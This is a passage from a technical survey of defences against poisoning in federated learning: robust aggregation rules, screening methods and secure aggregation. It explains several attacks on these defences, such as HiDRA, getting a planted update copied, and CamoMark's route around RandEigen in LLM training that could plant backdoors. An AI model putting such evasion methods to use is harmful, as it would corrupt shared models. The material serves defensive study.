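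### Losing honest minorities without any attack

Some robust rules do damage even when everyone is honest. Suppose six participants send +1 and five send −1. The average is 0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all give +1. The five participants who sent −1 have no influence, and if the groups stay the same, this happens in every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest participants who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. When the data were spread evenly, all three robust rules came within about 1 point of averaging.

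A robust rule should therefore have no error when there are no attackers. These researchers' definition requires the expected squared error to be at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates and $c$ is a constant. With no attackers, $\delta$ is zero, so the result must be the exact average. Centred clipping meets this definition when at most 10% of participants are malicious and its radius suits the spread of honest updates. Krum and the median don't meet it on their own.

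### Momentum and small groups

Since the unavoidable error depends on how much honest updates vary, reducing that variation helps every rule. Momentum, the running average described in the previous section, reduces the part that comes from chance. Each participant can compute it from its latest gradient $g_{k,t}$ and send the result:

$$m_{k,t}=\beta\,m_{k,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_{k,t}$$

Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the honest values in the ten-value example differed only by chance, their standard deviation would fall from about 0.12 to about 0.03. An attacker who kept sending 0.8 would then be about seven standard deviations from the honest average, up from less than two. Momentum doesn't reduce differences that arise because participants have different data.

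Bucketing, or averaging updates in small groups, reduces both kinds of variation. The coordinator shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. The variance between these averages is $s$ times smaller than between individual updates, and a participant with unusual data has some influence on its group's average. In the digit experiment without attackers, groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%.

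The drawback of grouping is that one attacker can corrupt a whole group. If ten participants are split into groups of two, two attackers will usually be in different groups and corrupt two of the five, which a median can still handle. Three attackers can corrupt three groups and control the median, although a median of the ten separate values would have withstood four. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi found that groups of two were usually enough.

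*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticises bucketing for relying on luck. Some shuffles group similar participants together, which leaves the groups as different as the individuals were. An attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the gross attack, every honest value becomes 1.0 because its eight closest updates are the honest ones, so the median is 1.0 rather than 0.95. The method gave consistently smaller errors than bucketing in the paper's tests, but it has to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does.

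### Adding copies of a trusted update

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the old rules are good enough if the coordinator first makes the set of updates more uniform. Its method, FoundationFL, builds two extreme updates from the largest and smallest values of each parameter across the participants' updates. It finds the participant whose update is farthest from the nearer of these extremes, adds copies of that update (by default, half as many as there are participants), and then applies the median or trimmed mean.

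This works well against the subtle attack. The extremes are 0.8 and 1.2, the chosen update is 1.0, and five more copies of it raise the median from 0.95 to 1.0. When a fifth of participants were malicious in the paper's tests, the method kept the error on handwritten digits within about 2 points of the error without an attack.

However, an attacker can try to get its own update copied. Suppose one of the two attackers in the ten-value example sends −10 and the other sends −4.4, halfway between −10 and the largest honest value. The second update is then farthest from both extremes, so the coordinator adds five copies of it. A trimmed mean that removes two values from each end, as the paper's default setting would, gives −1.48, so two attackers in ten have reversed the direction of the combined update. The median gives 0.8. This attack works with any number of parameters if the attackers repeat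 it in each one.

The paper's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the coordinator computes the added updates from its own clean data, while in the actual method they come from a participant. FoundationFL is therefore safer with the median than with the trimmed mean, and a coordinator that has clean data would do better to use that data.

### Why guarantees weaken in large models

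A small bias in each parameter adds up to a large one across the whole model. The subtle attack moves the median by 0.05. If the same thing happens in each of a million parameters, the total shift is

$$0.05\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=50$$

If the noise in honest updates is independent across parameters, those updates have a standard deviation of about 0.12 along any single direction. The attackers' shift is more than 400 times that.

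Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, divide rules into weak and strong on this basis. If $\epsilon$ is the malicious share and $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the variance of honest updates in the direction where they vary most, the largest possible bias, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\sqrt{\epsilon d}\,\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}\quad\text{(weak)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}\quad\text{(strong)}$$

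The median, trimmed mean and geometric median have weak error guarantees. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, for the median and trimmed mean, the larger error is unavoidable, whatever the proof, if nothing is known about honest updates except a limit on their variance.

Strong rules check for directions in which the updates vary too much. In the million-parameter version of the subtle attack, each malicious update is at a distance of about 200 from the honest average, and a typical honest update is at about 120. The malicious updates stand out because they all lie in the same direction, while the honest ones scatter in different directions. A filtering rule finds the direction of greatest variance, removes the updates farthest out along it, and repeats until the updates no longer vary too much in any direction.

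Finding that direction exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, a million parameters would take almost five years. Earlier implementations therefore split each update into chunks, for example of 1,000 parameters, and filtered each chunk separately.

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HiDRA that exploits this shortcut. It places the malicious updates just inside the filter's threshold in every chunk, so the filter removes none of them. A model with a million parameters is split into 1,000 chunks, and the total bias is about 32 times the bias in one chunk (roughly the square root of 1,000), which turns the filter's strong guarantee into a weak one. When a fifth of the updates were malicious, accuracy fell in several tests from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier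 attacks had lowered it by less than 5 points.

### A faster strong rule

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a rule that doesn't need chunks. RandEigen first projects each update at random onto far fewer dimensions, roughly preserving the distances between updates. At the paper's settings, a million numbers become about 1,400. The rule then estimates the direction in which the shortened updates vary most. It always removes the update farthest out along that direction and removes others at random, with a higher probability for those farther out. It keeps removing updates until the greatest variance stops changing, then averages the original versions of those that remain.

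The rule's computation is roughly proportional to $nd$, so it was more than 300 times as fast as older filtering at just over 8,000 parameters. It also has no fixed threshold that HiDRA can exploit. It resisted HiDRA and the other attacks in the paper's tests, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 points without an attack.

The method's proven guarantee is less impressive than its speed. The proof assumes that fewer than one in twelve updates is malicious, though the tests went up to one in five. It limits the expected bias to $\sqrt{20}\,(2/\epsilon+2)$ times $\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$. This multiplier doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but it is about 116 at a malicious share of one in twelve and gets larger as that share falls. For a model of a million parameters, the weak formula gives a multiplier of about 289 before constants, so the proven advantage is modest at that size and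 becomes large only for much bigger models. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might reach its goal without biasing any single round by much.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, describe RandEigen as the strongest practical rule for language models, but they also show that it can remove honest participants' updates. Some data owners train on text with a hidden statistical mark so that they can later check whether someone has misused a model trained on their data. RandEigen always filters at least once, even when no update is far from the rest, and it removed enough of these participants' updates to make several kinds of mark undetectable. Training on synthetic text was enough to make an update unusual, because the other participants trained on text written by people.

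The same paper also presents CamoMark, a method that gets past the rule by keeping each marked update close to the ordinary ones while pushing consistently in one direction. The mark survives in the finished model. An attacker could use the same approach to plant a backdoor, although Huang and colleagues did not test one.

### Matching the rule to the system

For a fleet of phones, a limit on the size of each update is the best starting point. Thousands of updates arrive per round, and few are likely to be malicious. Unusual users still influence the model because the coordinator shortens long updates instead of discarding them. Krum would have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates in a round of 6,500 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple limits worked as well as sophisticated rules against untargeted attacks when the number of malicious phones was realistic. A service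 that expects many fake participants needs a stronger rule or better identity checks.

In a consortium of ten hospitals, one malicious member supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, and honest members may have very different patients. Centred clipping with momentum is a good first choice, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend it for practical use. If the hospitals can't find a suitable clipping radius, they could use the geometric median with momentum and groups of two, which came close to centred clipping in the same study. Krum is a poor choice here because it builds each round's change from a single hospital's update. Even with 1,000 participants and no attack, Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, against 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 86.6% for averaging.

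Machines that all draw random samples from the same public dataset come closest to meeting the conditions in the proofs. Their honest updates differ mainly by chance, so the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lose little by discarding outliers, and larger batches or momentum make attackers easier to detect. For very large models, RandEigen has the best guarantee among the rules that are practical to compute. The coordinator should still set the assumed number of attackers from its threat model and round it up, because an estimate that is too low can void the guarantee.

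In any system, the coordinator should train once with the chosen rule and once with plain averaging, using only participants it trusts, and compare accuracy for each group the model serves. A rule that lowers overall accuracy by 1 point may have kept the model from learning from one hospital's patients or one language's speakers. If so, the coordinator can average updates in pairs before applying the rule, loosen the rule, or give that group a separate model. Each of these changes also makes attacks easier. Where participants' data differ widely, the coordinator must either accept some poisoning or exclude some honest participants.

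## Screening updates and participants

Screening methods try to decide whether the sender of an update is malicious, whereas most aggregation rules only limit the harm an update can do. The coordinator scores each update or participant, then rejects the suspicious ones or gives them less weight. Almost all of these methods need to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

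Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a screening method catches 95% of the malicious participants and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 malicious participants and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, or 59 in total. Its recall, the share of malicious participants that it flags, is 95%. Its precision, the share of flagged participants that are malicious, is only

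$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+49.5}\approx 16\%$$

About five in every six flagged participants have done nothing wrong. The table applies the same error rates to other systems.

| System | Malicious | Malicious participants flagged | Honest participants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 1,000 participants | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 phones | 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

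A coordinator could wait for a second flag before acting. If errors in different rounds were independent, about 9 malicious and 2.5 honest participants out of the 1,000 would be flagged twice in two rounds, and precision would rise to 78%. But a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates every round, so the method will keep flagging it. Which honest participants are wrongly flagged depends on the evidence the method uses.

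### Similarity between updates

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) present FoolsGold, a defense against Sybil attacks. They reasoned that fake participants with a common goal will send updates that point in the same direction, while honest participants with different data won't. FoolsGold therefore treats participants as suspicious if their updates are too similar.

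The coordinator adds up each participant's past updates to get a list $H_i$, then computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$\cos(H_i,H_j)=\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An attacker can't change it by scaling updates up or down. Each participant's score is its highest similarity to any other participant, and a high score means a low weight. At the paper's default setting, if at least one participant resembles no other, a participant keeps its full weight when its score is below about 0.38 and loses all of it above about 0.62.

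An honest participant may resemble a fake one by chance, so FoolsGold includes a correction called pardoning. Suppose two fakes have a similarity score of 0.99 with each other, and an honest hospital scores 0.5 with one of them. The coordinator multiplies the hospital's score by the ratio of the two scores, 0.5/0.99, which lowers it to about 0.25. The hospital then keeps its full weight instead of losing half.

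FoolsGold needs no clean data and no estimate of the number of attackers. It can use past updates only if the coordinator can recognise participants from one round to the next, which is often impossible with phones. Most of the paper's experiments compared only the current round's updates.

In one test, ten honest participants each held pictures of a different digit, and two fake participants held 1s labelled as 7s. Under plain averaging, the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack even with 990 fake participants and only ten honest ones. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. In one such test, it penalised an honest participant as if it were colluding with the attacker.

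Honest participants with similar data are most at risk. Two hospitals that serve the same city and whose updates have a similarity of 0.9 would both lose all their weight. An attacker who can imitate one hospital's updates could deliberately make that hospital lose its weight, and pardoning wouldn't help because the two scores would be equal. Fung and colleagues tested participants with overlapping data, and attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how much weight honest participants lost.

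Attackers can also make two fake participants' updates less similar without changing their sum, by adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from the other.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach and treats participants as suspicious if they differ from the majority. The coordinator compares the directions of every pair of submitted models and runs a clustering algorithm that must put more than half of them in one group, so at least six if there are ten participants. It discards the models outside that group, shortens any remaining update longer than the median length, averages the results and adds random noise to the new model. FLAME needs no data, but honest participants must be in the majority.

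Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to distinguish from honest ones. Their filter therefore aims only at models that point in a very different direction, and they rely on the size limit and the noise to deal with the rest. The standard deviation of the noise in each parameter is

$$\sigma=\frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

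where $S$ is the median length, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much changing the data can change the result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee.

This guarantee is weak for large models. With a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $1{,}000\,\sigma$. Keeping it no longer than a typical update, with $\delta$ at one in 100,000, requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,800. The definition then allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of $e^{4800}$ between clean and poisoned data, which is effectively no limit. The proof also covers only linear models, so only experiments support using FLAME on neural networks.

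FLAME can exclude an honest minority. If four of ten hospitals treat only children, FLAME may treat the other six as the majority group and exclude the four, so the model would learn nothing from them. Some older methods are worse in this respect because they always split the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one, even when nobody is attacking.

### Consistency with a participant's past

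*FLDetector* (2022) describes a method that compares each participant with its own history. The coordinator predicts participant $k$'s next update from its last one and from how the shared model has changed since:

$$\hat\Delta_{k,t}=\Delta_{k,t-1}+H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_t$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how updates change when the parameters change. For each participant, the coordinator averages the gap between the predicted and actual updates over several rounds. If these averages fall into two distinct groups, it removes the participants with the larger gaps and restarts training. This is meant to remove enough attackers that a robust aggregation rule can handle the rest.

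The method needs no clean data but, like momentum, depends on the same participants returning often. A hospital that installs a new scanner may look malicious because its updates stop following the old pattern.

An attacker can pass the test by being consistent. Suppose it trains honestly and adds the same shift $b$ to every update. The prediction contains $b$ because the last update did, so $b$ cancels out of the gap between the prediction and the new update. A participant that has trained on the same poisoned data since the first round may also be as predictable as an honest one.

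Differences between participants' data also make screening less accurate. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers for this reason, and Dao and colleagues found that FLDetector removed too many honest participants.

Newer methods also use update histories. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model to participants' updates over time and reject updates that lie too far from the expected pattern. They say this method detects adaptive attacks, and they tested it with up to half of the participants malicious. But their threat model excludes collusion and sophisticated adaptive attacks, so the results give little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who studies the defence first.

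### Comparison with trusted data

A coordinator with some clean data of its own can compare updates with a trusted reference instead of with each other. In the method that *FLTrust* (2020) describes, the coordinator collects a small dataset and trains on it each round to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. Each participant's trust score is

$$T_k=\max\left(0,\;\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\right)$$

The coordinator rescales every update to the length of its own update, $\Delta_0$, and averages them, weighted by trust score. Updates that point away from $\Delta_0$ get no weight. Because the coordinator doesn't rely on a majority of participants to set this reference, the method can work even when a large fraction of them are malicious.

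This screening depends on what the trusted data contain. Suppose a model has two parameters and the coordinator's update is (1, 0), because the trusted data don't affect the second parameter. An honest hospital with unusual patients sends (1, 1) and gets a trust score of 0.71. An attacker who sends (1, −0.5), with a backdoor in the second parameter, gets 0.89 and therefore has more influence than the hospital.

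*WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) screens participants by how well their models perform rather than by the direction of their updates. It was designed for shared network intrusion detectors. The coordinator runs every submitted model on a validation dataset and records its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the scores, calculates where each score falls on the cumulative curve, and averages a fixed number of the highest-ranking models.

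The Weibull curve doesn't affect which models the coordinator keeps, because a cumulative curve always rises with the score and so ranks the models in the same order as their F1 scores. In effect, the coordinator keeps a preset number of models with the highest validation F1 scores. If that number is smaller than the number of honest participants, the coordinator discards some honest models in every round.

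Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested their defence with 20 participants, 15% of them malicious, on two sets of network traffic. They report that it improved recall on the attacked class by up to 70% and the shared model's F1 score by 1% to 14% compared with other defences. They deliberately discard honest models that perform badly, arguing that these also make the shared model worse. This may be reasonable when a participant's data is faulty, but it also excludes participants whose traffic is rare and missing from the validation set.

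The validation set contains only examples that a model had already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. These examples are easy, so they may not reveal an attack that affects only difficult ones. Validation also misses backdoors whose trigger the coordinator doesn't know.

Dao and colleagues object that letting the coordinator hold clean data contradicts the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. This is true if the data come from participants, but a coordinator can also buy data or use public records. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that the coordinator generate a dataset instead. This avoids collecting private records, but the generated data may not represent unusual participants well.

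### Planting one backdoor to find another

BackdoorIndicator is a way to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Before sending out the shared model, the coordinator trains it to give certain labels to pictures unrelated to its task. Honest training tends to erase this planted behaviour. But as *Coward* (2025) explains, a participant who adds a backdoor that targets one of these labels tends to preserve it. The coordinator tests each returned model on the planted pictures, one class at a time. If the accuracy for any class is above a threshold, it flags the participant and assumes this class is the attacker's target.

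The coordinator needs unrelated pictures and must be able to alter the model before each round. It doesn't need clean examples of the real task.

Honest participants' models can also fail this test. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar pictures to an arbitrary class with high confidence, and *Coward* points out that this bias makes the test unreliable. A participant whose data come mostly from one class is probably especially likely to fail, because its model may choose that class for anything unfamiliar. In tests by Dao and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator caught most attackers but flagged many more honest participants than malicious ones.

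### Checking the data against physical laws

All of these methods look for signs of poisoning in the update or the resulting model. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, argue that this is too late, because an update computed from fabricated data is indistinguishable from an honest one. They propose that the coordinator accept a participant's update only if the participant's training data has passed a test.

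In one example, a group of water plants trains a shared intrusion detector. The detector learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. An attacker who adds readings from a real attack to the training data, as if they were normal, can teach the detector to ignore that attack.

Water plants obey rules that such data may break. If a tank has cross-section $A$ and water level $L$, then

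$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt}=\text{inflow}-\text{outflow}$$

A running pump should produce its usual flow, and a stopped pump should produce none. Software derives rules like this from a clean recording of the plant and allows for sensor noise. The coordinator rejects a participant if more than 1% of the rows in its training data break at least one rule.

The main experiments used SWaT, a small but real water treatment plant built for research. Nijsse and colleagues divided its normal records among ten simulated participants, three of them malicious. They also used WADI, a water distribution testbed, and BATADAL, a simulated city network. Across the three systems, the test rejected none of the 25 honest participants' datasets. At most 0.51% of the rows in any of these datasets broke the rules.

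On SWaT and BATADAL, the rule-based screening rejected every fabricated dataset in which the relations between sensors were wrong. One fabrication shifted the pump records by five minutes. Each sensor's readings still looked normal on their own, but pumps appeared to run without producing flow. Real attack recordings were harder to detect because many didn't break any rule that could be checked with the plant's measurements. On SWaT, five rules detected 12 of 35 recorded attacks, and nine rules detected 20.

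In the most demanding test, the attacker knew the rules and altered the poisoned readings to comply with them. With nine rules, 38 of 60 altered datasets still passed, but the alterations also weakened the poison. Together, rejecting the other datasets and weakening the poison removed 78% of the damage, averaged over five aggregation rules (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). The weakening alone accounted for 55%. Under plain averaging, the original attack had lowered the detector's catch rate for targeted attack readings by 11.7 percentage points, counting only the runs in which it did measurable harm.

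The 78% figure is probably optimistic for a new plant, because the researchers added the last four rules after seeing that the first five missed a ten-hour attack in the same records. With only the first five, rejecting datasets gave no statistically significant benefit beyond the effect of compliance. However, one altered flow meter read −62 cubic metres per hour, which a simple range check would probably have caught.

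The results only partly support the claim that checks on updates cannot detect false data. Plain averaging, the median and a size limit accepted every poisoned update, and FoolsGold accepted all of them in one attack. But FLTrust accepted only 8% to 11% and held the loss to between 1.4 and 2.0 points, compared with 6.0 to 8.6 under plain averaging. In a larger set of runs, it accepted up to 22%. A coordinator can therefore detect false data from updates if it has good data to compare them with. In these tests, FLTrust's trusted data came from the same plant as the other participants' data.

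The data check accepted every attacker who trained on honest data and then altered the update, so the coordinator still needs a robust aggregation rule. A more serious weakness is that nothing connects the data a participant submits for checking with the data it trains on, so an attacker can submit honest records and then train on poisoned ones. Nijsse and colleagues suggest auditing randomly chosen rounds by repeating the training, but this would reveal the data to the auditor.

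Such checks work only where independent measurements must agree. At WADI, nobody metered the consumers' demand, so the software found no reliable tank balances. Its seven pump and valve rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks. At a boiler and steam turbine testbed, it found almost no usable rules and accepted every dataset. Similar checks might work for vehicles, whose positions should match their speeds, or for accounts that have to balance. No equivalent law governs what someone types on a phone. A wrong diagnosis attached to a medical scan may not break any physical rule either, so a hospital group would need a second doctor to check a sample of the labels.

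### What to do with a flag

A flag should usually start a review, since most flags may be wrong. In the example with 1,000 participants, excluding all 59 flagged ones would cut the malicious share from 1% to about 0.05%, but it would also remove about 50 honest participants. Halving the weights of the flagged participants instead would leave a malicious share of about 0.54%, but the honest ones would keep some influence. Excluding the 50 honest participants may do little harm to the model if they are a random selection, but if they are the only speakers of one language, the model could lose its ability to handle that language.

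Reducing weight is the best automatic response to weak evidence. It suits fleets of phones, where nobody can investigate thousands of flags by hand. But it leaves an attacker some influence, so a steady bias can still build up over many rounds.

Stronger evidence justifies quarantining an update, which means leaving it out of the shared model but keeping a copy for comparison. The coordinator can train one version of the model with the quarantined updates and one without, then test both on each group the model serves. If the version without them does worse for only one group, the participants who sent them may be an honest minority. The coordinator shouldn't tell participants their exact screening scores, because an attacker could use them to find the threshold.

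In a small consortium, someone can call a hospital whose updates look suspicious. Its staff can check whether the scanners have changed, whether the training software is the approved version, and who has logged in recently. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* distinguishes malicious participants from unreliable ones, which may only have blurry or low-resolution images. The consortium should help an unreliable hospital improve its data instead of banning it.

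Physical checks make an investigation easier because they identify which rule failed, for example, that a flow meter should not read zero while its pump is on. Nijsse and colleagues also built a version that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a plant prove that its data passed without revealing the data, but this version hides the reason for a failure. It checks a random sample of rows and accepts an honest dataset 98.5% of the time. If each round's result were independent, an honest plant would have about a 31% chance of failing at least once in 25 rounds, so one failed proof is a reason to repeat the test.

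The coordinator should exclude a participant permanently only when an investigation confirms an attack or the participant repeatedly fails checks that honest participants almost never fail. Exclusion works best when identities are hard to replace, as with hospitals that have signed a contract. It is less effective when an attacker can rejoin by cheaply registering a new phone or account.

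## Checking updates that encryption hides

Most screening methods need to read each participant's update, and an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which some parameters change only if the phone's owner typed a particular word, so anyone who reads that phone's update can tell which of these words the owner typed.

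Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the participants' updates. The coordinator can then learn that somebody typed a particular word, but not who. It also can't compare individual updates, so it can't run Krum, a median or FoolsGold in the ordinary way. It can't enforce a limit on the size of each update either, because it can only ask participants to reduce the size of their own.

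### How the masks cancel

Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Participant $k$ sends

$$y_k=\Delta_k+\sum_{j\neq k}p_{k,j}\pmod R,\qquad p_{k,j}=-p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{k,j}$ is the mask it shares with participant $j$, and all arithmetic wraps around at $R$. Suppose $R$ is 100, and numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. Participants A and B send honest updates of +1, and C sends −11.

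| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +62, +17 | 80 |
| B | +1 | −62, +48 | 87 |
| C | −11 | −17, −48 | 24 |
| Sum | −9 | 0 | 191, which wraps to 91, or −9 |

If C had honestly sent +1, the coordinator would have received 36 from C instead of 24. Because the masks are random, neither number looks more suspicious than the other.

If C's phone loses its connection before sending, the masks it shares with A and B don't cancel. Participants therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of them can reconstruct a missing participant's masks. But a coordinator could then pretend that C had dropped out, collect the pieces and unmask C's update. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask. The others will help remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

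Bonawitz and colleagues' secure aggregation protocol still works if up to a third of participants drop out. When 1,024 participants train a model with about a million parameters, each sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. Secure aggregation therefore adds modest overhead, but it protects only privacy. A malicious participant can mask any update it likes, or use inconsistent masks that make the sum meaningless.

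Defences that work on the sum of the updates can still be used. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including applying only the largest changes in the combined update, adding noise to the new model, and training several models on random subsets of participants and combining the models' predictions by vote.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) restores the size limit with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A participant can't change a number after committing to it, and the coordinator can't read it. The coordinator can still add up the commitments without seeing the numbers inside, which ties each proof to the numbers that enter the sum.

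The proof shows either that every number in the update is within a range or that the update's length is below a limit. A proof of length must also check each number's range, because squares can wrap around. In the example above, a participant could send 10, whose square, 100, wraps around to 0, making the update's length appear to be zero.

Honest updates shrink as training goes on, so a fixed limit on their length becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues have participants report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A dishonest minority can't push the median outside the range of honest lengths, so the coordinator doesn't need proof that the reports are true.

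In tests, the limit stopped a single attacker from planting a backdoor in one round, and it stopped an attacker present in every round from planting one that affected common inputs. Backdoors for rare inputs still worked. With one attacker among 30 participants in every round, a backdoor for an unusual style of handwritten 7 reached 50% success after 75 rounds. On photographs, with one attacker among 40, a backdoor for rare inputs took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

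The proofs take a lot of computing time. For 262,000 parameters, each participant needed about 155 seconds to produce a proof on a fast machine and about 8 minutes on a slow one. The coordinator needed 19 to 20 seconds to check each proof. At that rate, checking a round of 6,500 phones would take about 35 hours on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

When the limit applies to each number separately, the coordinator can check only a random sample, which it picks after participants have committed to their updates. This cut the participant's time from 154 seconds to 9. If at least 0.5% of an update's numbers break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing all of them. But the same sample would miss a single oversized number about 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes so few numbers would have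 to be extremely sophisticated. That is reasonable for a backdoor, but one enormous number in the right place could wreck a model, and if the sample missed it, the coordinator would have to notice it in the sum.

Attackers can also sabotage RoFL. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it must abandon a round if any update fails its check. In the earlier example with 10 attackers among 100 participants, the attackers could force it to abandon about two thirds of rounds.

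EIFFeL removes the bad update and continues. Each participant splits its update into encrypted pieces, and the other participants jointly check a proof that the update is valid without seeing the whole update. EIFFeL can enforce any test that compares an update with public information, such as whether it points in roughly the same direction as one the coordinator computed from public data. It can't compute a median, which depends on the other hidden updates. EIFFeL works only if fewer than a third of participants are malicious. The coordinator can't read updates even if it cheats, but participants must trust it to want bad ones removed.

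*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with these two and with ACORN, a 2023 system with one version that only detects cheating and another that removes the cheaters. With 1,000 participants, the second version needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages per sum, and phones can drop out in each round, whereas Armadillo needs three rounds. Armadillo relies on a randomly chosen committee of participants, 512 in the tests, to help decrypt the sum.

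| System | Numbers per update | Time | Data sent per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | About 155 s per participant | 51–75 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 1,000 | 2.4 s for the whole round | 13.3 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 10,000 | 20.5 s for the whole round | 132 MB |
| ACORN | About 273,000 | 76 s per participant | 2 KB of proofs, plus the update |
| Armadillo | About 16,000 | About 15 s per participant | 660 KB |

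These measurements come from different machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. EIFFeL's figures also depend on compressing each update from 273,000 values to 10,000, which lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Its traffic grows in proportion to the length of the update, so sending all 273,000 values would take about 3.6 GB per participant per round. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

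Armadillo's privacy proof assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol, though it may try to learn private information from what it receives. RoFL claims privacy against a coordinator that cheats, but Ma and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for the version with size checks.

Two other designs make the proofs easier. In *PINE* (2023), participants split their updates among several servers, which check the length together. Participants don't have to trust any single server, but the servers must not all collude. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to deploy such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. *OPA* (2024) describes combining its method with a robust rule in which participants send only zeros and ones. Each participant then has to prove only that every entry is a zero or a one, and can shift each total by at most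 one. A −11 would count as a single vote for "down", but honest participants could no longer indicate how far the parameter should move.

### Computing a robust rule on hidden updates

Participants and the coordinator can in principle compute any aggregation rule without revealing its inputs, but comparisons make this slow in practice. A normal sorting program takes different steps depending on which number is larger, and those steps would reveal something about the numbers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a private version must often do as much work as the worst case requires, whatever the data.

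A system called BREA computes Multi-Krum this way, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. Among hospitals, those distances might show which ones have similar patients. Measurements by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues imply that a BREA round with only 1,000 numbers per update took about 3 seconds with 50 participants and over 3 minutes with 250. Other systems screen encrypted updates by their direction.

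Lesaignoux and colleagues solve a different problem, that of a consortium whose members are willing to show the coordinator their updates but don't trust it to combine them honestly. The coordinator reads every update, removes those that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest and proves to everyone else that it followed the rule. The proof hides which updates the coordinator rejected and how many, so attackers can't use it to find the rejection threshold. Producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and average accuracy loss under attack was below 4%. The method assumes that at most half of the members are malicious.

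### Summing in small groups

A coordinator can also divide participants into random groups, run secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the group averages. This is the bucketing method described earlier, with the individual updates hidden. Participants don't have to prove the size of their updates, and they share masks with fewer others, so this should take less computation and communication than one large secure sum.

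The groups have to be small enough that most contain no attacker. If a share $q$ of participants is malicious, a group of $s$ has at least one attacker with probability of about

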